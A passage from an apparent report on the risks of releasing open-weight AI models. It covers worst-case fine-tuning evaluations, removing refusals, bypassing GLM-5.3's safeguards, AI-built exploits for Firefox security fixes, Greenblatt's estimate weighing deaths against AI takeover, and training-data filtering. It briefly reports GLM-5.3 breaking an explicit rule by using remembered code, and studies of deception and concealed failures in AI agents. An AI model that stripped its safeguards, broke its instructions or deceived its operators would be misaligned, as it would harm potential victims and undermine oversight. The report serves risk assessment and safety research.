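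OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss gives the expert scores for the main biology tests.

| Test | What it covers | Expert score | gpt-oss after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form biorisk questions | Sensitive knowledge about creating a biological threat | about 20% | above experts |
| Tacit knowledge | Obscure or hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 63% for a strong individual, 80% for the experts' consensus | between the two |
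| ProtocolQA | Errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% for the median expert | below experts |
| TroubleshootingBench | Errors in unpublished procedures from experts' own work | 36.4% for a strong individual | below experts |

The model had a lot of written knowledge but was worse than experts at working out why an experiment had failed. That weakness mattered for the decision because a novice in a laboratory needs this kind of help.

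Wallace and colleagues also compared the model with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below High. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge and lower on the other three tests. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests, and the two models performed about equally on average.

The cybersecurity training helped very little. The specialized version scored slightly higher than the original on professional-level challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error. It also scored about three percentage points below o3. No model could complete any of five simulated network attacks unaided. The original gpt-oss never refused these tasks, so removing refusals didn't help. It failed mostly for general reasons, such as managing time badly, misusing tools and giving up too early on a promising approach.

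### The comparison with other open models

To estimate marginal risk, Wallace and colleagues compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the strongest of the four in biology, though often by a small margin. It was about equal to Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge and slightly better than DeepSeek's model on ProtocolQA. Its lead was statistically significant only on TroubleshootingBench.

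This comparison probably exaggerates what gpt-oss added, because OpenAI had not given the other models the same training or tools. In a fairer comparison, with gpt-oss as released and without a browser, another open model scored at or near its level on most of the tests.

The baseline changed while OpenAI was evaluating gpt-oss. At first, DeepSeek R1-0528 was the strongest open model available, and SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model with a browser. After Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out, OpenAI added them to the comparison and concluded that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art. The same weights might have counted as a modest advance if OpenAI had released them a little earlier.

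### The outside review and the decision to release

OpenAI asked for reviews of its method from SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI did not ask them to repeat the fine-tuning, because that would have taken too many resources. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as most urgent.

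METR (2025) made 17 of those recommendations. It pointed out that o3 had already beaten the expert score on three of the four biology tests, so a great deal depended on the fourth, ProtocolQA. OpenAI fixed errors in an earlier version of the test that had made models look better than they were. It also trained gpt-oss on more material of the same kind and added TroubleshootingBench, whose questions are not available online.

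OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds in advance for the scores that would put the model at High, but did not disclose them or the reasoning behind them. Outsiders can therefore see that the model fell short of experts on some tests, but not how close it came to OpenAI's thresholds.

The review had limits. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its published account. METR says it made one material edit at the company's request, removing a reference to a confidential draft, and did not change its conclusions.

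OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity even after this training, and the company published the weights in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues accept that the release may have added a small amount of biological capability. They also warn against relying on marginal risk alone, because open models could gradually reach High over a series of releases even if no single release makes a clear jump. They thought even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

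### Thinking Machines' assessment of Inkling

In July 2026, the American AI company Thinking Machines published the weights of Inkling, a model that accepts text, images and sound. Inkling has 975 billion parameters and needs at least 600 gigabytes of chip memory even when compressed, so few people can run it on their own machines. The company also released a smaller version.

Inkling was behind the frontier, even among open models. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports that it scored 63.8% on a test of command-line work, compared with 82.7% for the open-weight GLM-5.2 and 89.5% for the closed GPT-5.6 Sol. The company therefore asked mainly whether publishing the weights would add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models posed.

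Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes the assessment of its model Inkling. The company's own tests covered weapons-related knowledge, hacking, other harmful requests, and harmful prompts in 17 languages paired with harmless ones that looked similar. Four outside organizations also tested the model before release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for dangerous help with weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research for deception and sabotage. Thinking Machines also tested versions with their refusals suppressed and ran a fine-tuning study to find the model's worst-case abilities. It concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

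That conclusion is plausible, given how far Inkling trailed GLM-5.2. But almost any developer whose model is weaker than the best open one could reach the same conclusion, however dangerous the best one is. Thinking Machines accepts that matching existing models isn't enough. It considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customizing it, would make harmful abilities easier to use. The model card gives no scores for the versions with suppressed refusals, so readers can't check how large the margin was.

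The baseline had also risen in a year. In OpenAI's 2025 test, every model failed all five simulated network attacks. By mid-2026, GLM-5.2 was getting about 11 steps into AISI's 32-step simulated attack. The comparison is rough because the simulations differ, but a release could be considerably more dangerous in July 2026 than in August 2025 and still count as "no more dangerous than existing open models".

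For stronger models, Thinking Machines proposes a staged release that starts with options such as a monitored service or access for vetted defenders, and widens access only when the evidence supports it. The company notes that a model too risky to publish today may become less risky as defenses improve. A staged release also lets developers learn from real use while they can still withdraw the model.

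### What worst-case tests miss

Tests like these estimate what a skilled team could do with a model at the time of release, but people will keep the weights for years. Better tools, for example, can make the estimate outdated. Wallace and colleagues used fairly simple software around the model, and they cite research in which more elaborate setups, with one AI agent delegating work to others, improved results. Many of gpt-oss's failures in hacking came from poor planning and a lack of persistence, which better software might partly correct.

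Training methods and data will also improve. OpenAI's dataset was small and contained no previously unknown flaws in real software. Someone could also continue pretraining on the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out, something the company did not try. A later attacker could also train gpt-oss on answers from a much stronger model. Wallace and colleagues tried something similar, using successful solutions from a predecessor of o3, and found no improvement. This is some evidence that an old model has a limited capacity to improve, although it comes from one method in one field.

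Spending more on repeated attempts can make up for lack of skill. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level hacking challenges. On a live system, so many failures would probably alert the defenders. But an attacker searching a private copy of some software for flaws could keep trying without alerting them, and the attempts would cost less as computing gets cheaper.

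OpenAI also left better-resourced organizations out of its threat model. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that extensively retrains a model for legitimate reasons and publishes the new weights. An attacker could start from that version and would only need to remove any remaining refusals. People routinely build on each other's versions, so a realistic worst case may combine the work of several groups, most of them with no harmful purpose.

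Most of the tests are also indirect, because they measure whether a model can answer questions about laboratory work rather than whether a novice could do the work with its help. They provide little evidence about how many people would attempt an attack or how well existing defenses would stop them, which are the parts of Kapoor and colleagues' procedure that require evidence from outside the model.

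A developer could repeat the fine-tuning on its old models every year or so, using current methods. If a model turned out to be more dangerous than expected, the developer could at least warn defenders and correct the baseline for the next release.

### Greenblatt's estimate of deaths and benefits

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, AI safety researcher Greenblatt (2025) tried to quantify the risk of releasing a model that would fail such tests. Greenblatt considered models that can significantly help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons. In May 2025, Anthropic had said it could not rule out that its closed model Claude Opus 4 had this ability.

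Greenblatt estimated that releasing such models with open weights would kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation. The baseline is a world in which no such weights are public and closed models have good safeguards. Most of the expected deaths come from a small chance of a very large disaster. COVID-19 killed about 30 million people, by Greenblatt's figure, and the estimate assumes that open weights would raise the yearly chance of a comparable pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points:

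0.001 × 30 million = 30,000 deaths a year

Reaching 100,000 requires an increase of about 0.33 percentage points, or some allowance for pandemics worse than COVID-19. Greenblatt stresses that the number is very uncertain and depends especially on how many moderately competent people want to commit such an attack. A few well-publicized attempts could inspire many more.

At $1 million to $10 million per life, the damage would be $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. Greenblatt doubts that releasing the weights adds that much ordinary economic benefit over offering the same model as a closed service.

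Even so, Greenblatt thinks the benefits of releasing such models probably outweigh the deaths, because open release could help reduce a much larger danger, that future AI systems will take control from humanity. Greenblatt puts the probability of this at roughly 30%. Open weights help researchers outside the big companies study how to prevent a takeover, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do. Greenblatt expects AI takeover and other causes to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average, or about 1.6 billion people. On those figures, one year of open release would prevent more deaths than it caused if it reduced the expected toll by one part in 16,000.

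If so small a reduction in the larger danger is enough to outweigh the deaths, an equally small increase would be enough to decide the question against open weights. Greenblatt acknowledges that open weights could also increase the danger by helping outsiders make AI more capable. Nobody can measure an effect of one part in 16,000 on such a risk, so the conclusion depends on a judgment about whether open weights help or hurt overall. Someone who thinks a takeover is unlikely, or that companies could give safety researchers enough access without publishing weights, would have little reason to accept the deaths. Greenblatt agrees that better access for researchers would make the benefits of open weights much smaller.

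Greenblatt does not recommend campaigning for such releases, and considers it "unilateral and aggressive" for a company to make one. But he also advises people who worry mainly about a takeover not to campaign against them, partly because open models are popular and opposing them would be politically damaging. Companies should still keep their existing safety promises, test their models properly and filter virology out of the training data, which might reduce the risk by a factor of two or three. Better screening of DNA orders could remove most of the risk at this level of ability.

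Greenblatt would probably oppose open weights for more capable models, such as those that could speed up progress in AI algorithms by around 50% or copy themselves and survive without human help. Models that significantly accelerate bioweapons research would probably also be too dangerous to release, though Greenblatt is less sure about those.

In a reply, Vasco Grilo compared the estimate with past deaths from epidemics and pandemics, which killed an average of 0.0287% of the world's population each year between 1900 and 2023. That rate would mean 2.36 million deaths in 2025, so an extra 100,000 deaths a year would be an increase of about 4%. Grilo had little idea whether that was too high or too low and asked whether anyone had modeled it. Greenblatt knew of more formal estimates based on surveys of experts, but they were not yet public. Grilo's comparison also shows that an increase of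 4%, which is less than each step in the ten-release example, can mean 100,000 more deaths a year.

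## The same hacking capability in a restricted and a downloadable model

Greenblatt's figures are about releases that haven't happened yet, but two existing models allow a more direct comparison for hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview off general sale because of its ability to attack software. Less than five months later, the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, published the weights of GLM-5.3, which did about as well as Mythos Preview in one of Anthropic's tests.

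### Two releases in five months

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, describe it as the first model that could build a sophisticated exploit from start to finish on its own. An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a program to make it do something its makers didn't intend. Anthropic gave the model only to selected organizations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could find flaws in important software before attackers did. The company restricted access to gain time, because it expected other developers to reach the same ability eventually. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) predicted that in the following months attackers would make more use of flaws that were already known but not yet fixed.

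Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, and let only selected security partners use the model during that time. Z.ai released the weights before the end of the month. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying weights (*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026)). Concordia has written a risk framework with Z.ai, so it isn't a neutral source.

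Z.ai said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. A downloaded copy keeps the training but lacks those systems. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary limits with the permanent ones at Anthropic and OpenAI, which require organizations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting flaws.

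GLM-5.3 also shows how much a released model can improve with more training. It has the same base model as GLM-5.2, whose weights Z.ai published in June, and the company attributes all of the improvement to later training, including more reinforcement learning (eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*). Part of that training was hacking practice in controlled environments, but Z.ai still wrote in its model card that the model's hacking ability had grown "faster than we expected." If the developer was surprised, an outsider who tested GLM-5.2 in June would probably not have predicted how much that ability could grow in two more months. Another well-funded group could in principle have done similar training on the public weights, though without Z.ai's data and training system.

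### What the evaluations found

According to Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 is about as good as Anthropic's later restricted model, Mythos 5, at finding flaws but much worse at exploiting them. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. On ExploitBench, which gives the model a flaw and tests whether it can build a complete exploit, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%.

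Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with the older Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 reportedly produced a working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) gives these rates as 12% and 14%. The difference of about 1.5 percentage points is too small to distinguish the two models on this test, because the margin of error is roughly 4.6 points if every attempt counts as independent. Repeated attempts at the same flaw would tend to succeed or fail together, which would make the margin wider.

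GLM-5.3's safeguards were easy to bypass or remove. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues got past them 64% to 100% of the time, but did not succeed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

Anthropic competes with the developer of GLM-5.3. It sells closed models, accuses several Chinese labs of distilling Claude, and gains if customers and lawmakers come to see downloadable models as dangerous. This conflict of interest matters most for the comparison of safeguards, because Anthropic chose the attempts to bypass them and knows its own defenses best. The finding about ability is easier to accept. Anthropic had little commercial reason to announce that a cheaper rival had nearly caught up with a model it had called unprecedented, and other evaluators also found GLM-5.3 unusually strong.

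One of them was the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the government's standards agency, NIST. In an assessment published on September 17, CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model so far for hacking and estimated that the model was about four months behind the leading American systems, according to AsiaOne. When CAISI evaluated another open model, Kimi K3, it tested the closed American models with their safeguards switched off. If it did the same here, the four-month estimate compares what the models can do without safeguards. An ordinary customer of a closed service, whose requests pass through filters, might get less help with an attack than someone running GLM-5.3.

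On October 30, Japan's AI Safety Institute published a test of AI models on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google Chrome that runs JavaScript. *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, describes the test in detail. The model submits code, a program runs it, and the result earns up to 16 points. Each model got one try per flaw.

In the first run, GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points, far below its predecessor's 2.80. The institute found from the records that the model had submitted nothing for scoring in 32 of the 41 tasks. The institute then changed three settings in the software connecting the model to the test and reran both GLM models.

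| Model | Average score (of 16) | Flaws where it reached the top level | Flaws where it reached one of the top three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 8.34 | 8 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.22 | 1 | 19 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.37 | 0 | 5 |

An evaluator who stopped after the first run would have called GLM-5.3 nearly harmless. On October 2, the institute had reported, based on GLM-5.2, that advanced exploit-building had spread to open models only to a limited extent, and it had to revise that assessment within four weeks. The comparison with Opus 4.8 is less reliable than the comparison between the two GLM models, because the institute does not appear to have repeated the Opus test with the new settings.

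The three ExploitBench results for GLM-5.3 agree fairly well. Z.ai's 54.4% is equivalent to about 8.7 points, Japan's institute found 8.34, and CAISI found about 9.8 when it counted the best of three tries. This agreement makes the measurement more credible, since the three organizations have quite different interests. The results are weaker evidence about real attacks, because the test runs V8 without the browser's other defenses, and the flaws are old enough that the model's training data may include explanations of them or even finished exploits.

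The security company Irregular found direct evidence of that second problem when it asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source code. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, code the model remembered from training had helped it. The model could compare the altered program with the original it remembered, which no attacker or defender can do with a flaw that has always been there. Irregular has seen closed models do this too, so it may inflate the scores of both open and closed models on tests of this kind.

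In Irregular's main test, which was harder, GLM-5.3 faced 13 simulated attacks modeled on real incidents. It had to choose a route, carry out steps that depended on one another and recover from mistakes. It refused none of the attacks and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a separate assessment with somewhat different scenarios.

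### Why they disagree about the gap

All of the evaluators that compared open models ranked GLM-5.3 first, but estimates differ on how far it trails the best closed models. CAISI estimates four months, and Barry estimates six to seven using Epoch AI's index. In Anthropic's test, GLM-5.3 performed similarly to a model announced less than five months before GLM-5.3's weights were released. Irregular had seen closed models make similar progress starting with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, about eight months earlier.

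Much of this difference probably comes from the tasks being tested. GLM-5.3 is close to Mythos Preview at writing a single exploit for a given flaw, which is a short, well-defined task. Attacking a whole network also requires planning and persistence, which the UK's AISI had already found to be weaker in GLM-5.2. The results also depend on which model GLM-5.3 is compared with. Anthropic used a model from April, while Z.ai used Mythos 5 and Irregular used GPT-6 Astra, both stronger or newer. The claim that GLM-5.3 is "as good as Mythos" is therefore true only for one kind of task and the model that Anthropic first restricted, not for the best closed models available when GLM-5.3 came out.

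The comparison with GLM-5.2 may matter more for estimating marginal risk. GLM-5.2 reached the top level on none of the 41 flaws in the Japanese test, while GLM-5.3 reached it on eight. GLM-5.3 was a large step beyond what anyone could already download, even though a closed model could already do everything it did.

### From a security fix to a working attack

In the most realistic test, Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 attack a current version of Firefox through the "patch gap," the time between when a security fix is published in a program's source code and when the update reaches users' machines. During that time, anyone can read the fix and try to work out what flaw it repairs. The aim was to build a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer as soon as the page loaded (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*).

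The researchers gave the model a version of Firefox, some simple tools and the information public on the day of release. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) reports that it worked without further help after an initial instruction. The model successfully attacked all six versions that were current between September 17 and October 26. Linux.org.ru reports that each attack took 12 to 48 hours to develop, at a cost of roughly $1,000. In every case the model also independently rediscovered an unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 159 on October 27 after Epoch AI reported it.

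A similar attempt on Chrome cost about $100,000 and failed. This limits what can be concluded from the Firefox result, though a better model might succeed.

Anthropic ran a related test on Mythos Preview, which built working exploits for 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes. The two results can't be ranked because Anthropic counted individual fixes, while GLM-5.3 could choose which fixes to use and needed only one successful combination for each version. Both models did a job that used to depend on scarce experts. Anthropic's publicly available models could also build such exploits with their safeguards off, though fewer of them, so on this task the safeguards are much of what prevents ordinary customers from using the ability.

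### What the restriction achieved

A little under five months passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the end of August. Fasano and colleagues say Glasswing's members found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software during that time and the weeks after it.

Finding these flaws is a real benefit, but its size is uncertain, because the flaws still have to be fixed and other tools might have found some of them anyway. Ho (2026), in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, reviewed the public evidence and saw a clear jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

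The work was also far from finished when Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3. Before the release, Z.ai and its partners, including Tsinghua University and the security companies Qi An Xin and Venustech, found 2,436 verified flaws in 269 major software projects, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). More than 1,000 were medium or high risk, and some were in Android, Windows and macOS. It is not known how many of them Glasswing had already found. The unpublished Firefox flaw was still open more than six months after Glasswing began.

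Restricting access to a model may also hinder distillation, since distillers can't collect the outputs of a model they can't use. In this case it made little visible difference, since Z.ai reached a similar level within months, by its own account through reinforcement learning.

Even before GLM-5.3, Saxe argued in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that a weaker model anyone can download may do more harm than a stronger one with a few hundred supervised users. He points out that most cybercrime does not depend on one difficult task. Criminals break in, stay hidden, move through a network, sell access and collect payments, and a moderately capable agent could help at every stage. If they run it privately, no company sees the requests. His argument seems right for ordinary crime, but it is less clear that it holds for attacks on well-defended targets, where a little more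 skill may decide the outcome, as the contrast between Firefox and Chrome suggests.

### Real attacks

Public evidence of harm from GLM-5.3 is thin. Lambert said on October 6, only weeks after the weights came out, that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. The Japanese institute's report from the end of October mentions attackers who installed open-weight models on cloud systems they had hijacked, but it does not name GLM-5.3. In June, before GLM-5.3 existed, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) described the AI-made exploits seen in real attacks as still poor.

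Attacks are also easier to attribute when the attacker uses a closed model. Saxe cites two of Anthropic's reports on criminals and spies who used Claude to run their operations. Anthropic could write them because it had records of the requests, which Z.ai lacks for downloaded copies of GLM-5.3. If attackers moved from Claude to GLM-5.3, documented cases could fall even as attacks increased.

### The case for publishing

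Z.ai argues that defenders gain from the same abilities. It released OpenVuln, a service that scans code for flaws, alongside GLM-5.3. According to a WIRED story reposted by traeai, the model could also be a cheaper way for companies to check their own systems. In the Japanese test, GLM-5.3 needed an average of $3.70 per task at list prices to reach the first scoring level, compared with $7.26 for Opus 4.8. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.ai wrote with Concordia, adds that defenders can run an open model on their own machines and so depend less on a few closed providers.

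The best-known example is Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in after closed models had refused. Filters that can't distinguish a victim from an intruder block defenders during an attack, when they have no time to apply for special access. Small organizations may never get it. But Hugging Face needed a model that would read attack records, which takes much less skill than building new exploits. Developers of closed models could meet much of this need by registering defenders in advance and loosening their filters for analysis. The incident is a good argument for having some capable model without heavy filters, but a weaker one for releasing each new model that is better at hacking.

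Tse and colleagues also argue that misuse of the largest open models is concentrated among well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning these models takes a lot of computing power and expertise. Reports of GLM-5.3's size range from 320 billion to 700 billion parameters. Even at 4 bits per weight, that is 160 to 350 gigabytes, far too much for a laptop. But attackers can rent the hardware, and many criminals can afford $1,000 per Firefox attack. The Japanese report mentions that some take over someone else's cloud account instead.

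Another objection is that restriction can't work for long. Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and expects that everyone will be able to run a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. It concludes that governments should spend their effort on making systems harder to attack. That recommendation is hard to dispute, and the speed with which GLM-5.3 followed Mythos Preview supports the claim that restriction won't last. But delay still has some value, because defenders can do some of that work before attackers have the same tools.

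Whether defenders or attackers gain more after a release depends a good deal on what the defenders do. The more flaws they fix in public code, the more hints they leave for anyone reading the changes. Epoch AI therefore advises software makers to deliver fixes faster, and to avoid publishing fixes together if an attacker could combine the flaws. Software makers can follow this advice for a browser that updates itself, but not for equipment that its owners update once a year.

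### Biology and loss of control

Some of these points also apply to dangers other than hacking. One company's decision to restrict a model did not bind another, and a developer could be surprised by its own model's progress in any field. An open model published mainly for its coding ability also includes whatever else it has learned. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI found that the model was worse than American models at blocking sensitive biology questions.

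Biological capabilities may not reach open models as quickly as hacking did, and the hacking tests can't show whether they will. Z.ai could train GLM-5.3 by letting it practice hacking because a computer can immediately check whether an attack on software worked. No program can check whether a novice has managed to grow a virus, so hands-on biological skill might reach open models more slowly. Written biological knowledge, which models pick up in pretraining, might arrive just as fast as hacking skill.

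A head start also helps less in biology, because defenses take much longer to put in place than software updates do. Hackers attack constantly, so a large effect of open models should eventually show in the number of break-ins, whereas biological attacks are so rare that even several years without one would be compatible with a seriously increased risk.

The case provides only limited evidence about loss of control. In one of Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly used remembered code after the researchers had explicitly told it not to. That is a reason not to give it much freedom, but breaking a rule to get a right answer is very different from resisting its operators. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. AsiaOne reports that Reuters found at least 20 studies of deception, concealed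 failures and similar behavior in agents built on Chinese models, but no evidence that any of those agents had escaped its operators' control, as agents at American companies had. Open models might be safer in this respect, or they might only be some months behind.

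## Safeguards meant to survive modification

Anyone who downloads a model such as GLM-5.3 can fine-tune away its refusals and run it without the filters around it. A lasting safeguard therefore has to be in the weights and hard to undo. Researchers have tried keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start, and training a finished model so that it is slow to learn harmful skills.

### Filtering the training data

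Someone who removes a model's refusals can get at the information it learned in training. If that training never covered the dangerous subject, they also have to train the model on it, which should take far more data and computing power. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models from scratch, with and without text related to biological weapons.

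Their filter worked in two stages. First, a simple program searched all the training data for terms indicating sensitive biology, using a list that a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92% of the training documents contained fewer than two of these terms and were kept without further checks. A small classifier, trained partly on examples labeled by experts, then identified which of the rest were actually about the dangerous subject. Because the classifier processed only about 8% of the documents, it needed less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model.

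The researchers compared a strict version with a looser one. The strict version skipped the classifier and dropped every document the word search flagged, which was 8.4% of the main training data and 9.4% of the data for a shorter final phase. The looser version used the classifier in the final phase only, where it removed about 5%. Both versions also removed many harmless documents.

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. O'Brien and colleagues tested what the models had learned with the biology questions from WMDP, the benchmark Dombrowski and colleagues used to measure the safety gap. Some of these questions are easy to guess (always picking the longest answer gets 46% right), so the researchers dropped those that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side, and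 the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The researchers saw no loss from filtering on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

They then retrained the filtered models on biology text for up to 10,000 steps (each step adjusts the weights once) and about 305 million tokens. The models still showed substantial resistance. Earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, had failed within a few hundred steps.

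That is a lot of retraining by the standards of this research, but very little compared with the original training:

550 billion tokens ÷ 305 million tokens ≈ 1,800

The retraining took about 17 hours on two data-center chips, which costs roughly $100 at a rental price of $3 per chip-hour. That was not enough to undo the filter, but the experiment can't show whether $1,000 or $10,000 of retraining would be.

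The models were also small, and the researchers trained the unfiltered one only until it answered half of the original questions correctly. A larger model may learn more from each example, so the few dangerous passages that a filter misses could matter more. It might also work out a dangerous fact from harmless ones. Casper and colleagues regard both as open questions.

### When the prompt supplies what the model lacks

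A filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions from the summaries of scientific papers and asked each one with and without the summary. The filtered models and the unfiltered one all answered well when the prompt included the summary. Many AI systems can now search the web, so they could find such material themselves.

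The researchers argue that this adds little danger, because someone who can find the right paper could also read it without a model. That argument is convincing for a single fact but less so for a long project, where a model might combine hundreds of papers that a novice could neither choose nor understand. But a model that knows nothing about a subject may be bad at searching for it. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts are better than other people at finding answers in their own field, and that nobody, to their knowledge, had tested whether the same is true of large models. The value of filtering for biology depends a good deal on the answer.

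### Mixed results from other filters

Several other groups have also succeeded by filtering training data. Casper and colleagues cite work by Chen and colleagues, which also greatly reduced models' knowledge of subjects related to biological weapons, and by Liu and colleagues, whose filtered models withstood thousands of steps of retraining. Lee and colleagues got similar results by distilling models on filtered data, though their models had at most 500 million parameters and were retrained for at most 500 steps.

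OpenAI filtered hazardous material from the training data for gpt-oss, but according to Casper and colleagues, the company's own researchers found the filtering ineffective. It is hard to tell why it failed when the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* succeeded, because developers rarely disclose how much data they remove or how much computing power they use to remove it. O'Brien and colleagues looked at frontier developers that had mentioned filtering and found that none had given precise details of what they filtered or how they judged the result.

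Filtering has so far succeeded mostly with whole fields of science or engineering. It has done less well with narrow scientific topics, perhaps because a model can fill a small gap using related material in its training data. It also hasn't produced lasting changes in general tendencies, such as toxicity or willingness to answer harmful requests. Developers can't remove a tendency by leaving out a piece of knowledge, and a few examples may be enough to teach it.

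Filters are also hard to get right at full scale. Training data comes in many languages, and a list of English terms will miss most of them. A developer may not discover that a filter failed until the end of a long training run, and might then have to retrain the model from scratch.

Even so, the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, calls careful filtering of training data the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the statement, but it isn't a fully independent endorsement, because Stephen Casper was one of its lead writers and also co-led *Deep Ignorance*.

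### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the overlap with programming

Moonshot tried something similar for hacking. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training, as Constantin reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Moonshot said it wanted to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do. It also trained a version without the cuts and compared the two on its own test of exploiting real software flaws.

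| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

Moonshot met its aim on this test, because the released version scored below a rival open model and the uncut version would have scored above it. The share of tasks the model failed also doubled, from 9.5% for the uncut version to 19% for the released one. But even without the material that Moonshot removed, the released version's hacking score rose 47.7 percentage points over Kimi K3's, about five-sixths of the uncut version's 57.2-point gain.

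The most likely explanation is that hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out what it does in unusual cases, write a program, run it and fix whatever goes wrong. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company gave the new model much more reinforcement learning than its predecessor, across hundreds of subjects, and the new model is considerably better at coding. A developer can't filter out the skills used for hacking and still sell a good coding model.

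The comparison is a weak test of filtering in general, though. K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with more training, so Moonshot could filter only the later training data. Anything Kimi K3 had learned about hacking during pretraining remained. A more thorough filter, applied from the beginning, might have lowered the score further. All the figures come from one test that Moonshot designed and ran.

Outside tests suggest that the released model is still very capable. In July, CAISI found that Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps in AISI's 32-step simulated attack, while the best American models averaged 28.5. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, Anthropic's restricted model from June, across three new simulated networks with stronger defenses. Neither model completed the hardest network. These simulations differ from July's, so the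 results don't show exactly how much Moonshot's model had improved.

Kimi K3.1 Pro also refused none of AISI's hacking tasks, so the testers did not need to modify it to remove refusals. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that each successful attack cost about $42. Someone with suitable practice exercises could also try to restore the training that Moonshot left out.

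### Training a model to resist retraining

Filtering has to start before pretraining, the most expensive stage. Developers would rather add protection to a model they have already trained, and two related methods are meant to let them do this.

Tamper-resistant training tries to keep a model good at normal tasks while making harmful retraining slow. The developer repeatedly simulates someone's attempt to retrain the model for harm, checks how far the attempt gets, and adjusts the weights so that the next one gets less far. In simplified form, training minimizes:

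total loss = L(normal tasks; θ) − λ × L(harmful tasks; θ after k steps of simulated retraining)

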